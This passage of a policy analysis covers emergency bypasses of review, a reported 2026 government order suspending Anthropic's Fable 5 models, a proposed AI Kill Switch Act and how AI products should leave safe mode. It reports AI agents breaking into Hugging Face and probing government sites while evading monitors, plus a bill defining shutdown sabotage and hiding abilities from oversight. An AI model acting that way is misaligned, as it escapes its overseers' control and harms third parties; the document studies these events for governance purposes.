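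The maker doesn't have to show that there is an emergency, but it needs evidence because warnings can also do harm. Patients may stop taking a drug they need, and a long list of doubtful side effects makes the serious ones harder to find. FDA (2008) therefore limited the fast route to newly acquired information and required sufficient evidence that the drug causes the harm.

The requirement for new information would be useful to an AI company. Suppose a safety researcher argued in normal review that the chatbot should refuse all questions about diet pills, and lost. The requirement would prevent the researcher from simply making the change later as an emergency measure. They would need information that the reviewers hadn't seen, such as a hospital's report of a patient who had followed the chatbot's advice.

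### Urgent use of AI in the EU

The AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure, to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before release. Article 46 of the Act, reprinted in RGPD's *Article 46 Derogation from conformity assessment procedure*, contains two exceptions.

The first is an expedited review. A national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules, can authorise a specific system early for exceptional reasons, such as protecting lives or key infrastructure. It must still conclude that the system meets the Act's technical requirements, and the permission lasts only while the normal assessment continues. The authority informs the European Commission and the other EU countries, which have 15 days to object.

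The second lets police and civil protection authorities start using a system without authorisation in urgent situations, either for exceptional reasons of public security or because of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety. They must apply for authorisation during or after the use, without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced.

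AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 130*, from the Act's official explanation of its own rules, gives the reason that getting a new technology quickly may be crucial for people's health and safety. During a flood, for example, a rescue service might want a new system that decides which emergency calls to answer first. That system is supposed to reduce the danger from the flood, whereas on the Friday night in the chatbot example, the AI product itself is the danger.

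Under Article 5(3) of the EU AI Act, police normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority before they use live biometric identification in public places, for instance to match faces on a street camera against a list of suspects. In an urgent case they can start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours, according to RGPD's *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices*. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and discard the data and results. For searches of recorded footage, the political agreement on the Act allowed 48 hours, according to the Council of the EU.

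Only Article 5(3) has much practical effect so far. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms in *Prohibited practices* that the prohibitions in Article 5 have been in place since 2 February 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, adding prohibitions to Article 5 but leaving the 24-hour rule unchanged.

The amendment didn't change Article 46 either, and that article has applied since 2 August 2026. But the amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts. So Article 46 is an exception to requirements that companies don't yet have to meet.

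Article 46 also depends on having an authority ready to receive applications and refuse them. Without one, letting people act first and apply afterwards provides little control. EU countries had until 2 August 2026 to set up their market surveillance authorities, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The amending regulation gives delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for the postponement.

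### Bypass towards caution and bypass towards use

A bypass towards caution means skipping review to reduce a danger, for example by adding a warning or switching something off. A bypass towards use means skipping review to start using something or to use it more freely. The table compares the five permissions.

| Rule | Who may act | Condition | Direction | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
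| Nuclear plants, 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) | Plant staff, once a licensed senior operator approves | Public needs protection immediately and no adequate permitted action is apparent | Caution | Immediate notice to the NRC of listed events |
| Aviation, 14 CFR 91.3 | Pilot in command | Emergency in flight that needs immediate action | Caution | Written report if the FAA asks |
| Drug labels, 21 CFR 314.70(c)(6)(iii) | The drug's maker | New information and sufficient evidence that the drug causes the harm | Caution | FDA review of the new wording |
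| AI Act, Article 46(2) | Police or civil protection authority | Urgent public security reasons or an imminent threat to life or safety | Use | Application without undue delay; stop and discard outputs if refused |
| AI Act, Article 5(3) | Police | Justified urgency | Use | Application within 24 hours; stop and discard data and outputs if refused |

None of these rules lets a company release an unreviewed product on its own initiative. Article 46 requires a company to get the authority's permission first and lets only certain public bodies begin without it. The drug maker can act alone, but only to warn people.

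This difference makes sense because, as with fail-safe defaults, people tend to notice a mistake that restricts a product and overlook one that permits too much. The EU's requirement to stop and discard the outputs is only a partial remedy. If the police arrest someone because of a false match and delete the match a day later, that person has still spent a night in a cell.

AI companies can face emergencies like those Article 46 covers. Suppose criminals have locked a hospital's computers, and its technicians want a model's help to analyse the malicious code, but the AI company's filter blocks questions about hacking. Turning the filter off for the hospital might save lives, but it might also help the criminals if they are the ones using the hospital's account. Under a sensible policy, modelled on the first part of Article 46, a second person would confirm by phone who is asking and then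 allow access for that customer alone, for perhaps 12 hours. The call might take 15 minutes. In the worst cases that delay could do real harm, but skipping the call would encourage criminals to pose as hospitals.

It is not always obvious whether a change adds or removes protection. The nuclear and aviation rules depend on purpose, so an operator may start a pump as well as stop one if that protects people. Purpose is hard for a company to check, since the manager who wants to block the chatbot's warnings about sleeping pills can claim to be fighting misinformation. The drug rule depends mainly on what the change does, which is easier to verify. Blocking those answers removes a warning, which a drug maker would have to wait for approval to do, even though it looks cautious because the chatbot tells users less. A company should therefore judge a change by whether users lose protection, not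 by whether the model's output becomes more limited.

### What a company can copy

The rules tend to share five conditions: a narrow purpose, a named actor, a short period, a later review and consequences for abuse. Not every rule has all five. For example, a drug maker's new warning doesn't expire, and a pilot may never have to write a report. An AI company can adopt all five in its safe-mode policy, but some of them are much weaker without an outside regulator.

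The narrow purpose of these laws is the easiest part to copy. A company could use the nuclear rule's test for alternatives almost unchanged, so that the engineer may write a new instruction for the chatbot only if no prepared message, stop or rollback would obviously protect users well enough. The company should also keep other kinds of urgency out of the policy. US nuclear plants may depart from their licences for national security under a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.54(dd), which requires an emergency established by Congress or the president. Executives who want a quick route for commercial crises should likewise write a separate rule with its own approver.

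A company can also easily name who may act, but that person's authority is less secure than a nuclear plant operator's. A senior operator at a nuclear plant holds a licence from the regulator, while an on-call engineer's authority comes from an employer, who can take it away after one expensive false alarm, even if the employer has promised not to punish honest mistakes.

Companies can enforce time limits better than the law can, because software can end a permission automatically. But what should happen at the deadline depends on whether the company skipped review to loosen a restriction or to add one. If the company turned off a filter for the hospital, the filter should come back on automatically after 12 hours. If the engineer switched off dangerous medical answers on Friday night and nobody has reviewed the decision by nine on Saturday, the answers should stay off and the system should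 page someone more senior.

Later review suffers most from the lack of a regulator. The FAA can ask any pilot for a report because it doesn't work for the airline. Inside a company, the person entitled to ask may be the manager who wanted the change. Reports should therefore go out automatically, including to at least one recipient the company can't easily ignore. This could be a large customer whose contract entitles it to a short account of every bypass within, say, five working days. Large customers would have more reason to read these accounts than most board members, since their own products depend on the model, and they could take their business elsewhere. But they would mainly look after their own interests, and might object more to a cautious stop that cost them sales than to a risky change that didn't.

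The last condition is difficult to meet because heavy penalties also deter honest people. Breaking Article 5 can bring a fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An engineer who feared a comparable penalty would avoid using the switch. The EU's other sanction, making people discard what they gained, is a better model for a company. If a reviewer finds that a team sent an ordinary feature through the emergency route, the company can withdraw the feature and put it at the back of the normal review queue.

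Sending a team to the back of the queue deters false emergencies only if reviewers catch enough of them. Suppose a team skips review to release a feature 15 working days early, and the feature earns $4,000 a day, or $60,000 in total. If reviewers catch the team after two days, it keeps $8,000 but loses $40,000 by waiting another ten days at the back of the queue, a net loss of $32,000. If reviewers catch one false emergency in three, cheating earns an average of about $29,000. If they catch nine in ten, it loses an average of $22,800. A company that reviews every bypass can make cheating unprofitable without threatening anyone's job, but one that checks only a few would need harsher penalties.

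Unlike these laws, a company's policy also can't change a legal duty. The company can promise not to discipline engineers for breaking its own rules, but it can't excuse itself from a contract that guarantees a customer uninterrupted service or a law that requires approval before a change. The company's lawyers should look for such conflicts when they write the policy, because an engineer won't have time to read the contracts during an emergency.

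## What changes when a government orders the shutdown?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, and within five hours Anthropic had withdrawn both from everyone. A company that decides to stop its own product can choose a stop that its existing switches can carry out, but under a government order it has to use those switches to carry out whatever stop the government describes.

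### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, passes risky requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defending computer systems. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House he was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, according to a Politico report summarised by Digital Today.

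Accounts of what followed differ. Politico reported that the government gave Anthropic 24 hours to take the models down voluntarily. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official described hours of requests early on Friday 12 June, while a source at Anthropic described a 1 pm call that gave the company 90 minutes and mentioned a national security threat without further details.

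The written order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. That evening, the software developer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) records the first failure at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order, with an error message that included an instruction to use Opus 4.8.

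Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. By then Anthropic was working with the government on a classifier to block the bypass Amazon had found. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

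### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government never published its evidence. The fullest public defence of the order came from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, in a post on X reported by Fortune (2026). Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the bypass, which he said made a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused.

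Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed that the danger was serious. The company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Nobody had shown it a case that led to harm. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to bypasses, so a general rule of withdrawing models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases.

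Anthropic's later tests supported its account, since every model it tested could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. But Anthropic had the most to gain from that finding, and Amazon had little reason to invent a fault, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. The government may also have known who was trying to use the bypass, which tests on other models would not reveal. The danger looks modest on the published evidence, but much of the evidence is unpublished.

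In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic had already reported that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true, because strong safeguards may still have one unacceptable gap, but outsiders can't tell whether these did without seeing the evaluation.

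### Is using a chatbot an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

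In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal basis plausible but uncertain. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This rule fits a model's weights best, since anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But people who use Fable 5 over the internet never receive the weights. A control on the weights alone would therefore have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign staff, including some researchers who might have been needed to fix the problem. Rozenshtein thought the law might also cover dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack. A ban on all foreign use would then depend on whether Anthropic's filters worked, which was the point in dispute.

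Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after Bloomberg published the letter, was more sceptical. Lutnick had relied on a rule about military intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet the order applied to people from every country. He had also named the models themselves rather than any dangerous answers. In 2016 the Commerce Department said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that foreign companies copy models by training on their answers, so access gives the technology away. The essay's counterexample is compiled software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it, but the rules don't treat showing it to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

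On 23 June, a legal technology company sued over the order. Anthropic itself complied and negotiated. A strong legal argument is of limited immediate use to a company facing an emergency order, because the company has to obey or risk penalties long before a court rules.

### A switch too coarse for the order

The order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic's switch could only turn each model on or off for everyone, so American users lost access to the models too. Officials had earlier pressed Anthropic to take the models down altogether, but the written order did not require that.

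Cutting off only the users the order covered would have created other problems. To sort hundreds of millions of users by nationality, Anthropic would have had to collect passports or similar documents, which would have seriously intruded on users' privacy and created a tempting target for thieves. Location is easier to check, but blocking by location would have missed some people the order covered, such as a French engineer in Chicago.

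A more practical way for a company to prepare for an order like this would be to keep a verified list of hospitals, power companies and other important customers, with a switch that admits only them. Mythos 5 was restored before Fable 5, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government could name the organisations that would use it. Under the original order, even the listed customers would have had to exclude foreign employees, so the list would have helped only once Lutnick agreed to cover their staff. It would still have given the two sides something to agree on during the first weekend.

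Customers also needed switches. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to look for any internal tool, coding environment or automated agent that might send requests to the suspended models, especially one that adopted the newest model automatically. It also warned that moving to another model could require a review of contracts, data handling and validation. A hospital that had tested a tool with Fable 5, for example, could not assume it would work equally well with Opus 4.8, even if the error message suggested switching to it.

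### No finding, no standard and no set way back

Kessler told Congress that an "is informed" letter does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary applications for export licences. The government had therefore skipped part of its normal review. That can be reasonable in an emergency, but nothing required anyone to complete the review afterwards.

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions and kept them in force "until further notice". It explained how to apply for a licence, but Anthropic did not know what it would have to prove. The closest thing to a public condition for lifting the order was a social media post in which, according to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said he wanted the restriction to end once Anthropic had fixed the flaw.

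On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had relied on, whether it had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and who could restore access and by what criteria. A company should be able to answer the same questions about its own safe mode before using it.

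Anthropic has since proposed part of a standard, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each bypass on four things:

- how much it adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little skill and effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could discover it

Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first, given Anthropic's tests. With a shared scale, the two sides could at least have argued about the same thing in June. But the companies drafting the scale sell or host the models, so a government should be wary of adopting their thresholds without testing them.

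### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the June letter, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would create a dedicated power to stop AI systems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, the law would not at first cover a new model such as Fable 5, which was three days old when the government acted. The Department of Homeland Security could adjust the definitions each year.

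Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model's output, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department must consider milder steps when it writes the detailed rules, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. It must also consider whether a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure.

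The secretary of homeland security could order a stop only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- the system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or from a shutdown mechanism
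- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The secretary would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify compliance and report to Congress on why it gave the order.

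A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. It might therefore wait a week for a decision from the official who ordered the shutdown, and much longer for an independent one.

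Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its AI. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year would take in more each day than the maximum fine, so the penalty is weakest against the largest developers.

The bill sets out a clearer process than Anthropic got, but it has no clause on how an order ends. It also leaves export controls unchanged, so a future administration could still send a private letter instead.

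The bill might not have applied to either of the cases its sponsors cited. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* reports that they pointed to Fable 5 and to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The bill excludes incidents that occur within structured testing. In the Fable 5 case, researchers discovered the known way around the model's safeguards while testing it, and anyone who used it would be making the model serve their goals rather than its own. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach also began inside a structured test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The department might argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents reached another company's systems, but an emergency law should state whether it does.

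Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could order a shutdown quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that officials were more likely to misuse the power, and that companies might meet the legal minimum and stop competing to be safer. His objection about speed is strong for attacks that take minutes, but weaker for a fault that persists for days because the company won't withdraw a profitable model.

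In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### Stopping powers in Europe and Asia

Few laws written for AI let a government order a shutdown. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop something in only seven: the EU's AI Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws, a Vietnamese law and California's AI Transparency Act. The California requirement concerns customers who remove the labels that identify AI-made content. Only three of the seven deal with halting a system while it is running. The survey leaves out general laws that happen to affect AI, and the law that stopped Fable 5 is not on its list, so it understates what governments can do in practice.

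Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to include a stop button or something similar for whoever oversees the system, but no public authority may press it. The requirement is one of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, most of which the EU has postponed.

Since August 2026, Article 93 of the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model such as Fable 5. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that is up to $600 million, the same as 30 days of the maximum American fine. The Commission's power covers whether a company may offer a model on the European market, so it would not necessarily stop an agent already at work.

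Perez also criticises how the Act coordinates a stop. A business that suspends a risky system must inform the supplier and the authorities, and the supplier must warn its other customers, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents run from two to fifteen days. The American bill is better on this point because it requires confirmation and an inspection.

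China's emergency rules require companies to act first. Under measures for human-like chatbots that took effect on 15 July 2026, a provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the records. Companies must also plan how to end a service securely. Regulators can suspend a service, and can order the company to stop providing it if the company refuses to correct a problem. Perez argues that the Chinese rules mainly serve to control information. Rules from 2023 require providers to stop generating illegal content, which can include political speech, as soon as they find it.

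The table compares powers that public authorities have, or would have, to order a stop.

| Law | Who may order it | Trigger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Several regulators | The provider refuses to correct a violation, or the circumstances are serious | Usually comes after warnings and an order to correct |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | No single agency is responsible |
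| Vietnam, Law on AI (2025) | State management agencies | A serious incident | Waits for an incident to happen |
| US, AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of homeland security | A covered incident | No rule for ending the order |

Korea's trigger is the most useful of these in a real emergency because it lets an official act before anyone dies. But if twenty agencies can order a stop and none has a duty to, each may wait for another to act. Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete because it gives both companies and the state a defined role in stopping a system.

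### Models on other companies' machines

A government that orders a developer to shut down a model assumes that the developer controls it. Anthropic announced that it would restore Fable 5 to its own services on 1 July and to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms "as quickly as possible", which suggests that those platforms needed separate work. Greenberg Traurig warned customers that a secondary platform might keep sending their requests to a suspended model unless the customers intervened.

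Agents are harder to shut down because the model may run on its developer's servers while the program that gives it tasks runs on a customer's. If the developer stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the customer shuts down the program, somebody can restart it elsewhere. Perez lists six places where a stop could act, from the model to the power supply, and found no law in force that covers the servers, the chips or the electricity.

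The need to coordinate all these companies is one of the better reasons for public authority. When the Conficker worm began spreading in 2008, antivirus firms, domain registries and service providers worked together voluntarily to contain it. One participant later said that the group could not force anyone to do anything, because people would have quit.

No American order, however, can make a foreign company withdraw a comparable model. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the systems that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. If those tests were right, an attacker who wanted the help described in Amazon's report could have got it from another model throughout the 19 days, while people defending their own systems had lost Fable 5.

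### The case for public authority

Companies have a financial reason to delay a shutdown, and a company that counts only its own share of the harm will wait too long. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic made that kind of mistake when it refused on 12 June. Anthropic itself says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in law.

Officials have the opposite incentive, to order shutdowns too readily, because people will blame them much more for an attack they failed to prevent than for the work users could not do during a needless shutdown. Suppose a withdrawal costs $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the danger is real. It is then worth doing if the probability of danger is above 5%, but an agency that counts only a tenth of the cost will order it at a probability as low as 0.5%. At that probability, 200 withdrawals would cost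 $10 billion and prevent $1 billion of harm on average. Requiring an agency to publish its reasons makes such errors more embarrassing, and so less likely.

Orders issued on a pretext are harder to guard against. A few months before the order, the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after contract talks broke down, according to Fortune (2026). In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), administration officials complained that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity, and one said that everybody called the company a bad actor. The defence secretary publicly celebrated the export controls. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that nobody had explained why the government singled out Anthropic, and that public guidance on the threat and its remedy could have ended the speculation.

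There is evidence on the other side. The warning came from Amazon, not from Anthropic's opponents in government, and OpenAI also delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 that month, though in response to a government request rather than an order like the one Anthropic received. This evidence doesn't settle why officials acted as they did. But even an order given for good reasons invites suspicion if the government keeps the reasons secret and has recently fallen out with the company.

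A shutdown order can also keep putting pressure on companies after it ends. The executive order had set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the scheme. After one private letter, a company deciding whether to volunteer has to consider whether it will receive the next one.

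On balance, a government power to stop AI products seems justified, because some companies will wait too long and no company can stop all of a widely distributed system. Officials should be able to use the power quickly, but it should be hard to use in secret. For instance, an official could order an immediate stop as long as the company receives the technical finding the same day and an independent evaluator checks it within a week. If the finding relies on secret intelligence, a judge or an evaluator with security clearance could review that intelligence in private.

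Companies can prepare for such orders without waiting for a law. If someone claiming to be from the health ministry calls on a Friday night and demands that the chatbot go offline, the engineer needs a way to tell an official from a hoaxer or a competitor. Perez warns that a system which obeys anyone who sounds plausible is easy to hijack. The engineer could switch on the prepared chest pain message immediately, since it does little harm if the call is a hoax. They could then call the ministry back on a number the company already has before taking any larger step.

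## How should a product leave safe mode?

In the Friday night example, the chatbot's medical answers have been off for twelve hours by Saturday morning, and nobody has reported more bad advice. The lack of reports isn't evidence that the fault is gone, because the chatbot hasn't been giving any medical answers. Deciding when to turn them back on needs a more careful review than deciding to turn them off.

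### Why leaving needs more review than entering

Leaving safe mode restores the powers that a product lost on entering it, often while the cause is still in doubt. For example, a pause under OpenAI's 30-minute rule can begin because nobody could rule out a problem in time. A company can restart a harmless chatbot that an engineer stopped by mistake, but restarting a harmful one puts users in danger again, and they may trust it more than before because they have heard that it is fixed.

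Waiting for review also does less harm when a product is leaving safe mode than when it is entering it. In the earlier model, a 24-hour review allows 2,400 units of harm if the fault continues during the review, but only 48 if the fallback is running. If the fallback itself does a lot of harm, the company should spend more on reviewers so that the review finishes sooner.

NIST's controls for safe mode and recovery follow the same pattern, but commercial pressure pushes against it. Customers complain every day about a missing feature, but nobody can identify the people the restriction has protected.

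### OpenAI's return from the July 2026 pause

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused research runs with a blanket stop. Once it had restored a limited way of running code, it reviewed each workload before restarting it. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

Reviewing paused workloads one at a time can be slow. If a company has 300 of them and each review takes two hours, five reviewers will need three weeks. OpenAI reduced repeated work by setting common security standards and moving workloads into environments that met them. Reviewers can check a shared environment once, which leaves less to examine in each workload.

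Moving safety and alignment research first, as OpenAI did, makes sense if it helps make other work safer, but it may not be the least dangerous work to restart. The agent that broke into Hugging Face had been taking a cybersecurity test, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on 18 August, a significant number of workloads and its largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold. The company was training at a smaller scale first to see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked.

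A month later, in the September breach, a training run failed to stop automatically, and OpenAI paused for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. This time, while still paused, the company announced its conditions for restarting. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had to confirm it had closed the gap in its controls and do more red-teaming.

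The second condition proved useful because OpenAI's testers, which were teams of AI agents, found previously unknown flaws. The company fixed them before resuming on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If OpenAI had only repaired the original gap, it would have restarted with those flaws in place. A restart review should also be free to decide against bringing something back. OpenAI chose not to resume training the model involved in the breach, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

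The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a lower standard than finding no route at all, but testing cannot prove that none exists.

OpenAI appears to have judged for itself whether it had met its conditions. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a separate pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

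During the second pause, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Staff would then have to justify continuing in writing even when nothing had gone wrong, so a restart after an incident would follow a familiar procedure.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI used a more specific test before restoring access to its model for long tasks. It recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model through them again with new safeguards. OpenAI reported that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. Replaying the original failure is an obvious test for any product leaving safe mode. Since a model may not repeat what it did, the company should run each case many times and also try new ones.

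### When the restart causes the failure

On 4 March 2026, requests to several OpenAI models failed or slowed down for about 30 minutes because of the way a circuit breaker's protective pause ended. OpenAI (2026) described the sequence on its status page:

1. A circuit breaker paused part of the scheduling system that assigns computing capacity to models.
2. Other automated systems, which manage capacity, kept running. They queued up changes based on out-of-date information.
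3. When the pause ended, all the queued changes ran at the same time.
4. The changes took several inference engines out of service at once, leaving some models short of capacity.
5. Engineers reassigned machines by hand until error rates returned to normal.

OpenAI doesn't say how long the queue was, but a hypothetical example shows how one could grow. Suppose a model needs five more machines, and a program checks every ten minutes whether it has them. Because the scheduler is paused, the machines never arrive, so the program requests five more at each check. After three hours, the queue contains 18 requests for 90 machines in total.

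OpenAI planned safeguards to stop queued actions from running in large batches after a long pause. It also planned better ways to see what a circuit breaker is doing. Staff can't prepare for a restart if they don't know that part of the system is paused.

A similar queue can build up while an AI agent is paused. If a shop pauses its refund agent on Friday, 2,000 requests may be waiting on Monday. Some customers will have asked twice, and staff may have paid others by hand. Before restarting the agent, the shop should check the requests against its current records and delete duplicates and any that have already been paid. The agent should then work through the rest slowly enough for someone to notice a mistake. A drill that only tests the stop would miss this problem, so the shop should practise the restart too.

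### Facebook's "break glass" measures

Before the US presidential election of 3 November 2020, Facebook prepared 63 temporary measures to slow the spread of potentially harmful posts. It called them "break the glass" measures. Much of what the public knows about them comes from a leaked draft memo by staff of the January 6th Select Committee (2023), which investigated the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The memo is critical of Facebook, but it gives dates for a dozen measures, including these:

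| Measure | Introduced | Lifted before the attack | After 6 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show posts less the more likely they seemed to incite violence | Late October | 2–3 December | Restored, then lifted on 25 January |
| Freeze comments in groups with a lot of hate speech and incitement | October | 1 December | Restored, then lifted on 29 January |
| Show posts less if they contained keywords for claims of voter fraud | 5 November | 30 November | Restored for two other false claims, then lifted on 30 January |
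| Favour higher-quality news sources | 7 November | In steps, 1–10 December | Restored on 13 January, then lifted on 16 February |
| Stop recommending groups less than 21 days old | 4 October | No | Kept |

By early December, Facebook's indicators of violent incitement had returned to their pre-election level, and the company set 8 December as its target for lifting the measures. It lifted at least 34 of the 63 but extended several others because staff were still worried about violent comments.

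A fall in the indicators is an unreliable exit condition, because the measures may have caused it, in which case lifting them could bring the incitement back. Facebook weakened some measures in steps, but it finished within ten days. Congress was due to count the electoral votes on 6 January, almost four weeks after the last step, so a calm week in December was weak evidence about the most dangerous day.

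Facebook also lifted three measures too early, including the freeze on comments, because of what a staff member called an "execution error". The company decided not to restore them, judging that this wasn't "worth the risk". On 16 December it lifted a limit on how many people a user could invite to a group each day, but it didn't assess the limit's effects until February. It found no significant effect on the outcomes that staff cared about most. It also noted that the limit had restrained 400 people in a "Stop the Steal" group, which disputed the election result, on a single day in November.

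Rioters entered the Capitol soon after 2 pm on 6 January. Facebook began restoring measures that day, and its managers approved several more at emergency meetings after the violence began, according to Fortune (2021).

### Did lifting the measures matter?

Frances Haugen, a former employee who leaked internal documents, accused Facebook of lifting the measures "to prioritize growth over safety" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). Facebook's head of integrity rejected the criticism in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (Rosen, 2021). He wrote that the company had turned some measures off gradually as the warning signs receded and had kept many until the inauguration on 20 January. He called it "absurd" to blame the attack on how Facebook had handled one part of its plan, and held the rioters and those who incited them responsible.

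The two sides agree on more than it may seem, since Facebook could have lifted 34 measures and still kept up to 29. They disagree about motive and effect, and the evidence on motive is mixed. Committee investigators wrote in Just Security that people who wanted bold action at social media companies met political resistance more often than openly financial resistance. But in February 2021 Facebook's growth team "urgently" asked to end the restored limits on groups because they were slowing growth.

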